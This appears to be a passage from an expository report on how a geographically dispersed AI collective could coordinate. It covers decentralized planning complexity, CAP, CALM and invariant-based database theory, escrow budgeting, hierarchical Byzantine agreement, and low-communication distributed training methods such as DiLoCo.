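| 0.1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

Contact barely helps when matching matters little. When matching matters a lot, local decisions without contact are only slightly better than the fixed plan, and a full exchange cuts the loss by about half. Clusters that share goals therefore still need to communicate, but sharing goals makes it safer to let a cluster act alone, since in this model local decisions beat the fixed plan at every value of δ. That advantage would shrink if small mismatches did a lot of damage, as they often do in software.

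Business historians had long disagreed about firms whose managers favour their own divisions. Alfred Chandler held that coordination requires a managerial hierarchy, while Alfred Sloan ran General Motors with powerful division managers who coordinated through committees. Alonso and colleagues modelled such a firm with two divisions, where each manager gives a weight λ to his own division's profits and 1 − λ to the other's. The managers can report their conditions to a headquarters that decides for both, or talk to each other and decide for themselves. Messages cost nothing, but managers can exaggerate.

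Headquarters makes better decisions than local managers only when both the managers' bias (λ) and the need for coordination (δ) are large enough. Local decisions are better for any positive, finite δ if λ is above ½ but below 17/28, or about 0.61. They are also better when δ is small. A greater need for coordination doesn't always favor headquarters because, as δ rises, headquarters pays less attention to local conditions, so managers exaggerate more to get its attention. Managers who decide for themselves become more willing to listen to each other as δ rises.

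If copies share their goals completely, λ is ½ and both arrangements do equally well. No copy has a reason to exaggerate, so whoever decides has the same information and makes the same choice. Who should decide then depends on costs that this model leaves out, above all slow or broken links. These favour local decisions, because a cluster already has its own information. A hub is still useful for choices that must be identical everywhere.

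Copies can still conflict, because a cluster whose instructions reward it only for finishing its own component has a λ above ½. Dependence alone does not cause such conflicts. In another of Victor and Blackburn's examples, the sales and credit managers depend on each other equally whether a customer is reliable or doubtful, but they disagree only about doubtful customers.

Agents with the same goal can also fail because they choose different ways of working together. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a team in which one agent divides a problem into parts while another expects the team to debate complete answers. Either method is reasonable alone, but mixing them is not, and small changes in prompts can switch a team from one method to the other. The paper proves that, in its model, more communication is neither necessary nor sufficient for stable coordination.

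Xie and colleagues then built methods that steer agents towards a single convention. On reasoning and planning tasks, the versions that adjusted only the prompts scored an average of 4.3 percentage points higher than comparable methods, and those that also trained the models scored 8.5 points higher. The tests did not measure the effects of distance, but a hub could choose the convention before work starts, send it to every cluster, and seldom need to update it.

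### How hard is it to plan for separate agents?

Even a team with shared goals and a common method may be unable to compute its best plan. Researchers often model this problem as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) defines formally. In the standard cooperative version, each agent sees only part of the world's state and chooses an action. The combined actions determine the agents' shared reward and the probability of each possible next state.

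In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, an online copy of work from the early 2000s), Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best plan is much harder when two or more agents each see only part of the state. When one agent can see the whole state, the time needed grows modestly with the size of the problem. With several agents and partial views, the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no method can solve every case in time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. The hardest cases probably need time that grows as an exponential of an exponential.

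The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose an agent acts for five steps, with two possible observations and two possible actions at each. Its plan must give an action for every series of observations it might have made. There is one such history at the first step, two at the second and 16 at the fifth. That makes 31 histories and allows 2³¹ plans, about two billion. Two agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of plans. Over 20 steps, one agent's plan must cover 1,048,575 histories. The agents cannot simply plan separately, because the best action for one depends on what the other will do after observations that the first never sees.

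The problem is much easier if the agents do not affect each other's surroundings. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) defines this property, called transition independence. For two agents with local states z and actions a, the chance of a joint change is the product of two separate chances:

p(z₁, a₁, z₁′) × p(z₂, a₂, z₂′)

For example, two clusters can survey different regions without affecting what the other will find. The value of each cluster's discoveries still depends on what the other finds, because a duplicate discovery is worth less than a new one.

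Raphen Becker and colleagues studied such problems in 2004. Each agent can see its own local state, so it can plan by state and time and ignore the history. With two local states, a 20-step plan has at most 40 entries instead of more than a million. Goldman and Zilberstein showed in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011, first published in 2004) that the problem is then NP-complete, so a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one. The hardest cases are still difficult, though far less so than in the general problem.

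Occasional synchronization can also make planning easier. If two agents share everything they have seen every five steps, each needs to plan for only 31 histories from any shared starting point. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) uses a related idea. Its agents work separately between exchanges that carry a penalty, which is similar to how distant nodes work in the hybrid.

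Most real tasks may be easier than the worst case, which is taken over every problem that fits the definition, including artificial ones in which each observation matters to everyone. The worst-case results also concern finding the best possible plan, while a collective usually needs only a good one. For tasks with no fixed end, *Policy Iteration* notes that no algorithm can always find the best plan, but its own method comes within any chosen margin of the best in finite time and memory, though that time can be impractically long.

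The results also do not show that a central planner would do better in practice. A hub avoids the problem only if it receives all the observations soon enough to use them, and the delay in sending them may be the reason for deciding locally. The easier cases are a more practical guide because they favour dividing a task so that one cluster's actions seldom change another's situation.

### Dependencies that appear during the work

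A planner can group dependent tasks only after learning how they depend on each other, and much of that becomes clear only during the work. Two clusters may write parts of a program for weeks before a test shows that both change the same file. Planning in a hierarchy can even hide such dependencies. Simon observed that an outline can show relations between major parts and within each part, but has no place for a relation between details of two different parts, which is therefore easily lost.

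A collective can tolerate moderate mistakes of this kind. Suppose it synchronizes every 10 hours because it expects the mismatch to grow at a rate of b = 0.02, but the true rate is four times as high. It then loses an average of 0.5 hours per hour worked, compared with 0.4 at the best interval for the true rate. If the true rate is 25 times as high, it loses 2.6 hours per hour worked, so the clusters do more harm than good until somebody notices. The collective should therefore begin with short intervals and lengthen them only when tests find few conflicts.

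An AI collective can also regroup its agents. If two agents at different sites turn out to need each other constantly, one site can send the text of its agent's work to the other, which starts a new copy of that agent. People cannot move between offices so easily. If the change takes two hours of work and the separation wastes half an hour a day, the collective recovers the time in four days. Regrouping is harder when the work depends on a laboratory or on a very large local data set.

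Another approach is to keep the early design work in one cluster and divide it once the interfaces between the parts stop changing. Until then, a local disaster could destroy the work, although keeping copies of the drafts elsewhere would limit the loss. Clusters can also report a change to a shared interface without waiting for the next scheduled exchange.

None of this works if no cluster notices the dependency, so the collective needs to test the whole system frequently, as well as its parts. Even good tests cannot help much if dependencies change faster than the collective can find them and regroup. Some strategic tasks may be like this, and they are better kept in one cluster despite the risk of losing that cluster.

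## How do computer networks separate local from global coordination?

Engineers who build distributed databases and phone services face a simpler version of the AI collective's problem. Their machines are far apart and the links between them sometimes fail, but users expect quick and correct answers. Computer scientists have worked out, and in some cases proved, which operations a machine can safely finish alone.

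### One request on a phone

Edge computing is the simplest example. Apple Intelligence, the AI system on Apple's phones and computers, runs some models on the device and others on servers through its Private Cloud Compute service. Apple built the current five models with Google. Two of them run on the device, and one of these has 3 billion parameters. According to cloudmagazin (2026), programmers use the same interface for local and server models, so an app does not need separate code for each.

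Suppose an email arrives on a phone. Apple uses a model on the phone itself to determine whether the notification is urgent. The phone's owner then writes a reply and asks the phone to proofread it. An earlier version of Apple's privacy page gives proofreading as an example of a task that may need more computing power than the phone has. If it does, the phone sends the request to the server, which returns the corrected text.

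If the connection fails, the phone can still rank notifications. Cult of Mac describes another feature that works in real time without any external server. Proofreading by the larger model has to wait, unless a smaller model's answer is good enough for the app.

This division works well because the phones barely depend on each other. A server can correct one person's email without any information about another person's. Thompson calls this pooled interdependence. Clusters in an AI collective have a harder problem because they share information such as budgets and plans, and their copies have to match.

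### What happens to shared data when a link breaks?

In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Consistency means that all nodes see the same shared state, and a partition is a break in communication that leaves nodes running but unable to reach each other. In 2002, Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved a precise version, now known as the CAP theorem:

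In an asynchronous network, no read/write data object can guarantee both availability and atomic consistency in all fair executions, including those in which messages are lost.

The terms have exact meanings:

- In an asynchronous network, nodes have no clocks and act only on the messages they receive and their own calculations.
- Availability means that every request received by a working node eventually gets a response.
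- Atomic consistency means that all operations appear to happen one at a time in a single order, as if on one machine.
- A fair execution is one in which no working part of the system has to wait forever for its turn to act.

The proof needs only two sites. Suppose they share a record that says "plan A", and then the link between them breaks. Someone at the first site changes the record to "plan B", and availability requires that site to confirm the change. Someone at the second site then reads the record. That site must also respond, but it has not received the change, so it returns "plan A". A single machine would have returned "plan B". Better software cannot prevent this, because the second site receives the same messages as it would if nobody had changed the record.

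Gilbert and Lynch proved that clocks do not remove this limit but do allow a useful compromise. A node requests the latest value from a central node, waits as long as a reply could take, and uses its own copy if none arrives. Its answers are correct unless messages are lost, in which case they may be out of date. This compromise is impossible without clocks, because a node cannot distinguish a lost message from a slow one.

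The same method would suit many plans in a hybrid. A cluster could ask the hub for instructions, wait a fixed time, and continue with the last agreed plan if none arrive. It would be a poor way to control a shared budget, because acting on an old balance is unsafe.

Designers of widely spread systems can choose what each site does when a link fails, and the choice can differ from one kind of data to another. The CAP theorem is often summarized as a choice of any two properties out of three, which is misleading because these designers cannot choose to have links that never fail.

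### The cost of agreement on ordinary days

The CAP theorem restricts a system only when messages are lost. An extension called PACELC also covers normal operation. If there is a partition (P), the designer has to trade availability (A) against consistency (C); else (E), latency (L) against consistency (C).

To survive the loss of a site, a collective has to keep copies of its shared records at other sites in advance. Even when nothing has failed, each change to a record then requires a choice. The site can wait for the distant copies to update, which is slow, or continue immediately and leave them out of date for a while.

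A system can make different choices during normal operation and during a network partition. Yahoo's PNUTS database normally let users read slightly old data to save time. But if a partition cut off the main copy of a record, PNUTS by default rejected changes to that record to avoid creating conflicting versions.

Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, used measured network delays to calculate how many conflicting changes a database could make each second. They assumed two-phase commit, in which every machine involved must confirm it is ready before any makes a change final. The table gives the result for the faster of two versions of this method.

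| Machines that must agree | Most conflicting changes per second |
|---|---|
| Two servers in one data centre | 1,125 |
| Eight servers in one data centre | 321 |
| Virginia and Oregon | 12 |
| Eight regions around the world | About 2 |

Agreement between Virginia and Oregon took 83 ms per change. This delay limits how quickly a database can make changes to the same item, because they have to happen one after another. Unrelated changes can happen at the same time, and a database can also group several changes into one round of agreement.

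Google's Spanner database accepts such delays to stay consistent across continents. It keeps several copies of each piece of data and confirms a change only after a majority of them have recorded it. If the reply that completes the majority comes from 10,000 km away, the change takes at least 100 ms. Keeping a majority of the copies in one region is faster, but a disaster there could then stop all changes, so the dispersal-clustering dilemma applies even to a single record.

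A delay of this size barely slows today's AI agents, but queues could be a serious problem. If 10,000 instances all need to change the same record and the database can make 12 changes a second, each instance gets a turn about once every 14 minutes. For now, a collective would gain more from avoiding records that every instance has to change than from moving its sites closer together.

### Which operations need agreement?

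A good test is whether new information can ever make an earlier result wrong. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, explain this idea through the CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity". Under the theorem, a program has a consistent distributed version that needs no coordination if and only if the program is monotonic. A program P is monotonic if, for any sets of inputs S and T,

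S ⊆ T implies P(S) ⊆ P(T)

More input can add to the output but never remove anything from it. Consistency here means the final result does not depend on the order in which messages arrive. This is weaker than atomic consistency, since a node may be temporarily out of date.

Hellerstein and Alvaro compare two routine database jobs. The first is finding deadlocks, in which tasks wait for each other in a circle. If one site has records showing that task 1 is waiting for task 2 and task 2 for task 1, reports from other sites cannot change that, so the site can report the deadlock immediately. The second is garbage collection, which deletes unused data. A file that appears unused at one site may still be needed at another, so a site must get reports from all the others before deleting anything.

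A deadlock is something that exists, while something is garbage only if nothing uses it. Similarly, one cluster in an AI collective can report that it has found a bug, but it must hear from all the others before reporting that nobody has found one.

Adding findings to a shared log is also monotonic, as long as the order of the entries does not matter. Each site adds its own entries, and when the sites next synchronize, each keeps everything that any of them wrote. Assigning the only telescope to one project is not monotonic, because two sites that are out of contact could assign it to different projects, and combining their records would give the telescope two users at once. Even a log needs global agreement if its entries must be numbered consecutively across all the sites.

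Sometimes a redesign removes the need for agreement. Servers for Amazon's shopping cart can add items in any order and combine their lists later. They can record removals in a second list, so that both lists only grow. Checkout is harder, because a server may process the purchase before a late change reaches it. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a version in which the checkout message lists all the earlier changes, so the server can wait for any that haven't arrived. Similarly, a cluster could deliver a finished component with a list of the design changes it depends on.

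*A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) reports that the "only if" half of the theorem fails when machines work in synchronized rounds and broadcast their messages to each other. This is probably because the rounds already provide some coordination. For networks without such rounds, *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) gives a more general proof that does not depend on a database model.

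*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to systems that can choose between several acceptable outputs, such as which node to make the leader. These systems must coordinate to make commitments, Hellerstein's term for irrevocable decisions that rule out a real alternative. Suppose three clusters vote between plans A and B. If the first two votes are for A, any cluster that sees them can announce the result, because the last vote cannot change it. If the first two votes are split, a cluster can safely say that there is no majority yet. Announcing that there will be no winner would require closing the vote, which is a commitment.

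### Keeping shared rules

Sites can agree on a result that is still unacceptable. Suppose two sites have copies of an account holding 100, and each pays out 80 while the link between them is down. When they combine their records, both correctly calculate the same overdrawn balance of −60.

Bailis and colleagues therefore start from invariants, which are rules that the data must always obey. A set of operations is invariant confluent if two sites that start from the same valid state and separately reach new valid states can always merge those states into another valid state. They proved that sites can stay available, obey the invariants and eventually reach the same state without coordinating if and only if the operations have this property. The table gives some of their examples.

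| Rule | Operation | Safe without agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| ID numbers are unique | Choose a specific number | No |
| ID numbers are unique | Choose any number from the site's own range | Yes |
| Every employee's department exists | Add an employee | Yes |
| Every employee's department exists | Delete a department | No |
| Every employee's department exists | Delete a department and all its employees' records | Yes |
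| A balance stays above a minimum | Add money | Yes |
| A balance stays above a minimum | Withdraw money | No |

Whether sites need to agree before performing an operation depends on both the operation and the rule it must not break. Two sites can each delete a different user without creating duplicate ID numbers, so keeping IDs unique doesn't require them to agree first. But if the rule is that at least one user must remain, they do need to agree, because together they could delete the last two.

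Bailis and colleagues analysed TPC-C, a standard database test based on a wholesale supplier, to see how much coordination a realistic workload needs. Ten of its twelve rules needed none. The other two required sequential order numbers. The researchers gave each order a temporary ID during most of the processing and assigned its official number on a single server at the end. On eight servers, their prototype handled 640,000 orders a second, while a conventional locking method levelled off at about 40,000. On 200 servers, the prototype handled 12.7 million orders a second, 25 times the previous best result.

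These servers were all in one region, so the test provides little evidence about intercontinental delays. It does show that a small amount of necessary coordination need not slow down everything else. In a hybrid, clusters could similarly work under temporary names and request an official decision from the hub only at the end.

### Dividing a budget in advance

Servers that share a balance normally have to agree on each withdrawal, but a method called escrow lets them handle most withdrawals locally. Bailis and colleagues give the example of a $100 bank balance divided among five servers, each of which can pay out up to $20 without contacting the others.

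The same method works for five clusters with a budget of 100. Each cluster receives a share of 20 and can spend it even when every link is down. Since no cluster can spend more than its share, total spending cannot exceed 100.

Suppose that cluster A has spent 18 and now needs 10 more, while cluster B has spent only 5. A has 2 left and B has 15. They can rebalance in three steps:

1. A asks B for 10.
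2. B reduces its own remaining share from 15 to 5 and records the transfer.
3. B sends the 10 to A, which then has 12 and can make the purchase.

The order is important. If the link breaks after the second step, neither cluster can spend the 10 until contact returns, but they cannot both spend it. At every moment,

money spent + shares remaining + transfers on the way = 100

Only A and B have to communicate. The other three clusters can keep spending throughout, although none of them tracks how much of the total budget is left.

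Escrow makes spending less flexible. If A is cut off after spending its share, it cannot buy anything more, even if the other four clusters have 80 between them. A purchase of 60 would need the full shares of three clusters. Unequal shares help when the collective can predict which clusters will need more. The collective could also hold back a central reserve, but clusters would lose access to it during a partition.

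The method works for anything that can be divided, such as computing time, hours on a single telescope, or permission to contact a limited number of customers. It does not help with a choice that has to be the same everywhere, such as which of two plans to follow.

### Agreement in two layers

Some decisions still need worldwide agreement, and some of the machines involved may be faulty or under an attacker's control. A fault is Byzantine if the faulty machine can behave in any way, including sending different false messages to different machines. In a flat protocol that tolerates such faults, all the servers exchange messages directly with each other, however far apart they are.

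*Steward*, by Amir, Danilov and colleagues, replaced this with a hierarchy. Servers inside each site run a heavy protocol that tolerates Byzantine faults, while the sites use a lighter one among themselves that only has to handle crashes and lost messages. The lighter protocol is enough because every message that leaves a site needs a joint signature from a large majority of its servers, so no single server can act on the site's behalf.

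To tolerate *f* faulty servers, a site needs 3*f* + 1 servers, and 2*f* + 1 of them must sign. With *f* = 5, the site has 16 servers and needs 11 signatures. Any two groups of 11 share at least six servers, and at most five of those can be faulty. Two contradictory messages could therefore both get 11 signatures only if at least one correct server signed both, which it will not do.

Normally, a change goes through five steps:

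1. A user sends the change to a server at the nearest site. The site's representative, a server that handles outside messages, forwards it to the site currently acting as leader.
2. The leader site's representative gives the change a number. The other servers there check that the number does not conflict with an earlier proposal, and tell each other that they accept it.
3. Once enough of them have accepted, they jointly sign the proposal, and the representative sends it to the other sites.
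4. The servers at each of those sites jointly sign an acceptance, which their representative sends to all the other sites.
5. A server treats the change as final when it has the proposal and acceptances from half the sites, rounded down. With five sites, this means the proposal and two acceptances.

If the user is not at the leader site, the change requires three long trips in a row, which carry the request, the proposal and the acceptances. At 50 ms per trip, this takes at least 150 ms.

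Amir and colleagues compared Steward with a flat protocol called BFT on an emulated network of five sites with 50 ms links. The table shows the maximum number of changes each protocol could handle per second, and its average delay with 15 users.

| Link capacity (megabits per second) | Steward: changes per second | BFT: changes per second | Steward: delay | BFT: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84 | 58 | 190 ms | 336 ms |
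| 5 | 84 | 26 | 190 ms | 600 ms |
| 2.5 | 84 | 6 | 190 ms | 5 s |

BFT sent more than twenty times as many long-distance messages per change as Steward, so slower links hurt its performance much more. Steward was limited by the computing needed for signatures. It could also answer simple queries within one site in about 2.9 ms, compared with 105 ms for BFT, though a local answer might be out of date.

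For these results, Steward used 80 servers, 16 at each of five sites, while BFT used 16 in total. The extra servers let Steward tolerate five faulty servers at every site rather than five in the whole system. The researchers ran one site on 16 real machines and used one computer per site to imitate the other four. The results do not include the time it takes to write to disk.

In a separate test, attackers knew the whole design and controlled as many servers at each site as Steward was built to tolerate. They could not stop the system or make its records disagree.

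The hierarchy slows recovery from some failures. Servers wait a long time before replacing the leader site, because they must first allow time for several changes of representative inside the sites. Under Steward's timing rules, with *f* = 5, this wait is at least 56 times as long as an ordinary site waits before replacing its own representative. Steward also needs a majority of its sites to be connected and working properly to make any changes.

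An AI collective would have more trouble meeting Steward's assumption about faults. Steward tolerates only a limited number of faulty servers per site and does not protect against an attacker who controls a whole site. Amir and colleagues recommend running differently written software on each server so that one flaw does not affect them all. Sixteen copies of the same AI model may well share the same flaws, so 11 signatures could all reflect the same mistake. A collective could use different models to check each other, but it would lose some of the convenience of having identical members.

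### Rules that nobody has written down

These methods work best when designers can state exactly what must never happen. Bailis and colleagues warn that their analysis protects only the rules, or invariants, that people have specified, so a database may follow every listed rule and still do something wrong if the list is incomplete. They found that specifying the rules took effort but was feasible for databases. Even so, nine of the 14 other workloads they examined had no such rules for their transactions, and they thought some of these specifications were probably incomplete.

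Plans are much harder to specify. Suppose one cluster decides to win customers with low prices while another promises lenders high profit margins. Each plan is reasonable alone and neither overspends the budget, but the company cannot carry out both. A rule could have prevented the conflict only if somebody had thought to write it beforehand. There is also no standard way to merge the plans afterwards, because combining two strategies, unlike combining two lists of findings, may not produce a workable result.

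Many judgments also hold only if no other cluster has found something that overturns them. For example, "this is our best design" becomes false once another cluster finds a better one, whereas "this design passed the test" stays true whatever the others find. A cluster can still act on a judgment that others might overturn before hearing from them, but it should prefer actions it can reverse.

Steward cannot fill this gap either. It can ensure that every site records the same decision under number 14, but it cannot check whether that decision was wise.

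A collective can still write explicit rules for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as spending money, signing contracts or deleting data, and treat its other decisions as provisional until the next synchronization. When users cannot state all their rules, Bailis and colleagues advise them to make the database behave as if it handled transactions one at a time. For an AI collective, the nearest equivalent is to send such decisions through a single hub. Every cluster that needs such a decision then depends on the hub and its links.

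## Can one model be trained across distant sites?

A model's billions of parameters change at every step of training, but small differences between copies do little harm, so distant sites can let their copies drift apart for a while and merge them later. Databases often can't allow this because they have to keep shared records, such as bank balances, exact.

### Why ordinary training synchronizes at every step

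A model learns from its data in batches, and for each batch the chips calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce the model's errors. In data parallelism, each site has a copy of the model and processes part of each batch. The sites then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so their copies stay identical. Chips normally exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. No site can start the next batch until the slowest has finished, so one failed chip can hold up the entire run.

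Ordinary internet connections are far too slow to train a large model across distant sites. According to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years to train over home connections that upload at 60 megabits a second. Training would require about 235,000 exchanges of data, each taking about eight days.

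Dedicated fibre makes the problem much easier. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a training run on 23 sites in the eastern United States, which would use 10 gigawatts of power and communicate over 4,800 km of cable. Each batch is so large that it takes about 5 seconds to process. Light crosses the network in 24 ms, and sending the gradients of a 72-trillion-parameter model takes about 200 ms more. Synchronizing at every step would therefore add at most five days to a 100-day run. Cruzes's limit of about 50 km still makes sense for chips that share the work within a step, but not for sites that only combine their results at the end of each step.

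The network would need 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates it would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. These figures are calculations, although the chip maker NVIDIA has tested a similar method between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Even then, every site has to finish every step, so a failure at one site delays the other 22 until the system is reconfigured to run without it.

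### Training apart and merging later

Sites can manage with much slower links if they synchronize less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced a way to do this, whose name is short for Distributed Low-Communication. It works in rounds:

1. All the sites start with the same parameters, θ_old.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data. Site m ends with its own parameters, θₘ.
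3. The sites average the differences between θ_old and their new parameters.
4. An outer optimizer uses this average to update the shared parameters, and the next round starts from the result.

With M sites, the update rule is

Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ_old − θₘ)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

An optimizer is a rule for using information about errors to change the parameters. An inner optimizer, AdamW, makes the usual small changes at each site. The simplest outer optimizer would subtract Δ from θ_old, which gives the plain average of the sites' parameters. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which also carries forward some of the movement from earlier rounds and produces much better models.

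Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.80. The differences are 0.10 and 0.20, so their average, Δ, is 0.15, and plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.85. If earlier rounds also lowered this parameter, momentum pushes it further down.

With eight workers, DiLoCo performed as well as fully synchronous training while communicating 500 times less. But using later measurements from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If this inefficiency keeps growing at the same rate, M sites need about M^0.195 times as much computing as one site to reach the same quality, or about 1.6 times as much for ten sites and 6 times for 10,000.

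The company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet. Its machines worked alone for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing, so they lost about 16% of their time.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reduced such waits. The original method reduces the total data sent, but it still sends the whole model at once. The streaming version divides the parameters into fragments and synchronizes each at a different step. Sites keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the merged version shortly afterwards. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) reports that this uses two to ten times less bandwidth than standard DiLoCo. But the sites still have to stay in step, so a slow or broken one delays the rest.

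### Letting each site set its own pace

Google DeepMind removed this last requirement in April 2026 with the method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. It divides the chips among independent learners, each with its own copy of the model. A central synchronizer merges their results and sends back updates, but no learner waits for it or for the other learners.

In the experiments, the model has 24 fragments, and the synchronizer merges one of them at each step:

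1. Each learner reports how many steps it has taken, and how many tokens it has processed, since it last received an update to the fragment.
2. The synchronizer waits for reports from a quorum of at least K learners. In most of the experiments, K is 1.
3. It waits slightly longer, for a period called the grace window, so that slower learners can take part.
4. It collects the fragment from every learner that has reported and merges the different versions.
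5. It applies the outer optimizer and sends the new fragment to the learners, which replace their own versions with it.

The grace window uses only spare time. A merger can take up to two training steps without delaying anything, so

spare time = 2 × step time − (time to reach quorum + time to synchronize)

If a step takes 5 seconds, reaching the quorum takes 3 and synchronizing takes 4, there are 3 seconds to spare. The grace window can use most, but not all, of that time.

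When the synchronizer merges a fragment, it gives each learner the weight

w = tokens × (tokens / steps)

This gives more weight to learners that have processed more data in total and more data per step. With tokens counted in millions, a learner that processes 24 million tokens in 24 steps has a weight of 24. One that has lost half its chips and processes 12 million tokens in 24 steps has a weight of only 6. A slow but intact learner that processes 12 million tokens in 12 steps has a weight of 12.

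Even a short grace window can greatly improve the result. In one experiment, eight learners trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of chips, which ran at different speeds. When the synchronizer waited for all eight, the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. With a quorum of one and no grace window, this rose to 100%, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window raised the score to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

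Merging the learners' changes with a simple average also shrinks them. The changes point in almost unrelated directions, so the average of 16 is only about a quarter as large as each one. For most of the model, the researchers therefore average directions and sizes separately. With 16 learners, this raised the average score on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6.

The Decoupled DiLoCo paper compares its design with the CAP theorem. In its version, consistency means that every chip has the same parameters, availability means that training continues when hardware fails, and partition tolerance means that it continues when links are slow or unreliable. Conventional training puts consistency first, while Decoupled DiLoCo prioritizes the other two. This is only an analogy, but it explains why the method works. A learner with slightly old parameters can still produce a useful update, so giving up consistency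 does little harm.

### Simulated failures and real distances

The evidence that Decoupled DiLoCo survives failures comes mostly from simulation. The researchers trained real models on thousands of chips at most, but interrupted the training as if there were more than a million. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so 1.2 million chips would have a failure every 26 seconds.

The table shows the simulated share of chip time spent on useful training. Elastic training can regroup the remaining chips and continue without the failed ones.

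| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Conventional, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares 88% with 27%. A fairer comparison is with the 58% for elastic training, which developers already use. The advantage comes from dividing the chips into smaller units. Eight learners of 150,000 chips each, 1.2 million in total, do as well as a single elastic system of 150,000 chips.

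Models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. With simulated failures at the rate expected for 1.2 million chips, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for elastic training. Three model sizes were also compared without simulated failures. The largest, with 9 billion parameters, scored 68.0 on text and 55.3 on images with Decoupled DiLoCo, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 with conventional training. Decoupled DiLoCo did slightly worse on images at all three sizes, but slightly better when a 2-billion-parameter model was trained for much longer. These results may not hold for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 70 times as many parameters as the largest model tested.

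The bandwidth figures are also calculations. For a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight sites with one-second steps, conventional training needs 198 gigabits a second (Gbps) to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 Gbps if it compresses each number to 4 bits, or 3.3 Gbps without compression. In a separate test, compressing to 4 bits barely affected the model, but compressing to 2 bits made its errors much worse.

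In one test over real distances, researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight learners in four regions of the United States, connected at 2 to 5 Gbps. Training was about as fast as with all the learners in one data centre. Douillard reports that it was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same kind of links. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning conventional training would have reserved more bandwidth. Still, the test is good evidence that separate clusters can train one model across a continent. How such training would fare in a disaster remains untested, because this test measured speed and the failures in the other experiments were artificial.

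### What stays tightly coupled

Each learner is a cluster. Its chips train in the conventional way, so they need fast links, and a single fault can stall them all. Spreading one learner's chips across the country would bring back the problem DiLoCo was meant to solve.

Dividing the training among learners does protect the model, because each learner has a full copy. Losing one site would destroy only its most recent work and its share of the computing power. If a learner returns after a long failure, it copies the current parameters from a healthy one while the others continue training. New learners can join temporarily in the same way. In one test, quadrupling the number of learners for part of a run cut the training time by 38%, compared with 20% for conventional training with the same extra chips.

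All the learners still depend on the synchronizer. It runs on ordinary processors, which the researchers expect to fail less often than AI chips, and it has a separate part for each learner. But the simulation modelled only chip failures, so its high scores do not show what happens if the synchronizer fails. Without it, the learners could keep training alone, but their copies of the model would drift further apart.

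Researchers are still working on how to handle old updates. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay*, from May 2026, proposes an outer optimizer for Decoupled DiLoCo that accounts for staleness.

### Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant sites. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes the better answers more likely. Writing the answers can take most of the computation, and machines can do it without contacting each other.

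Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model in this way on mathematics and coding problems. The work came from more than 800 nodes, by Epoch AI's count, many of them belonging to volunteers. Each cycle had four steps:

1. A central training cluster sent out the latest parameters, about 62 GB, through relay servers. This took an average of 14 minutes.
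2. The scattered machines wrote answers to the problems they had received.
3. Trusted machines checked that the answers came from the correct model, since some contributors might cheat.
4. The central cluster trained the model on the answers that passed.

In the run with shorter answers, the central cluster had enough checked answers about 22 minutes after each transfer, and training on them took about as long, so its chips were seldom idle. This required using answers from a version of the model at least two steps old. In an earlier test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on answers up to four steps old worked as well as training on fresh ones.

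The scattered machines did about 4.5 times as much computing as the central cluster, but only the cluster updated the model. A central orchestrator also assigned the work, and Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that it could be a single point of failure. INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that a hub can use distant machines, but not that those machines could continue without the hub.

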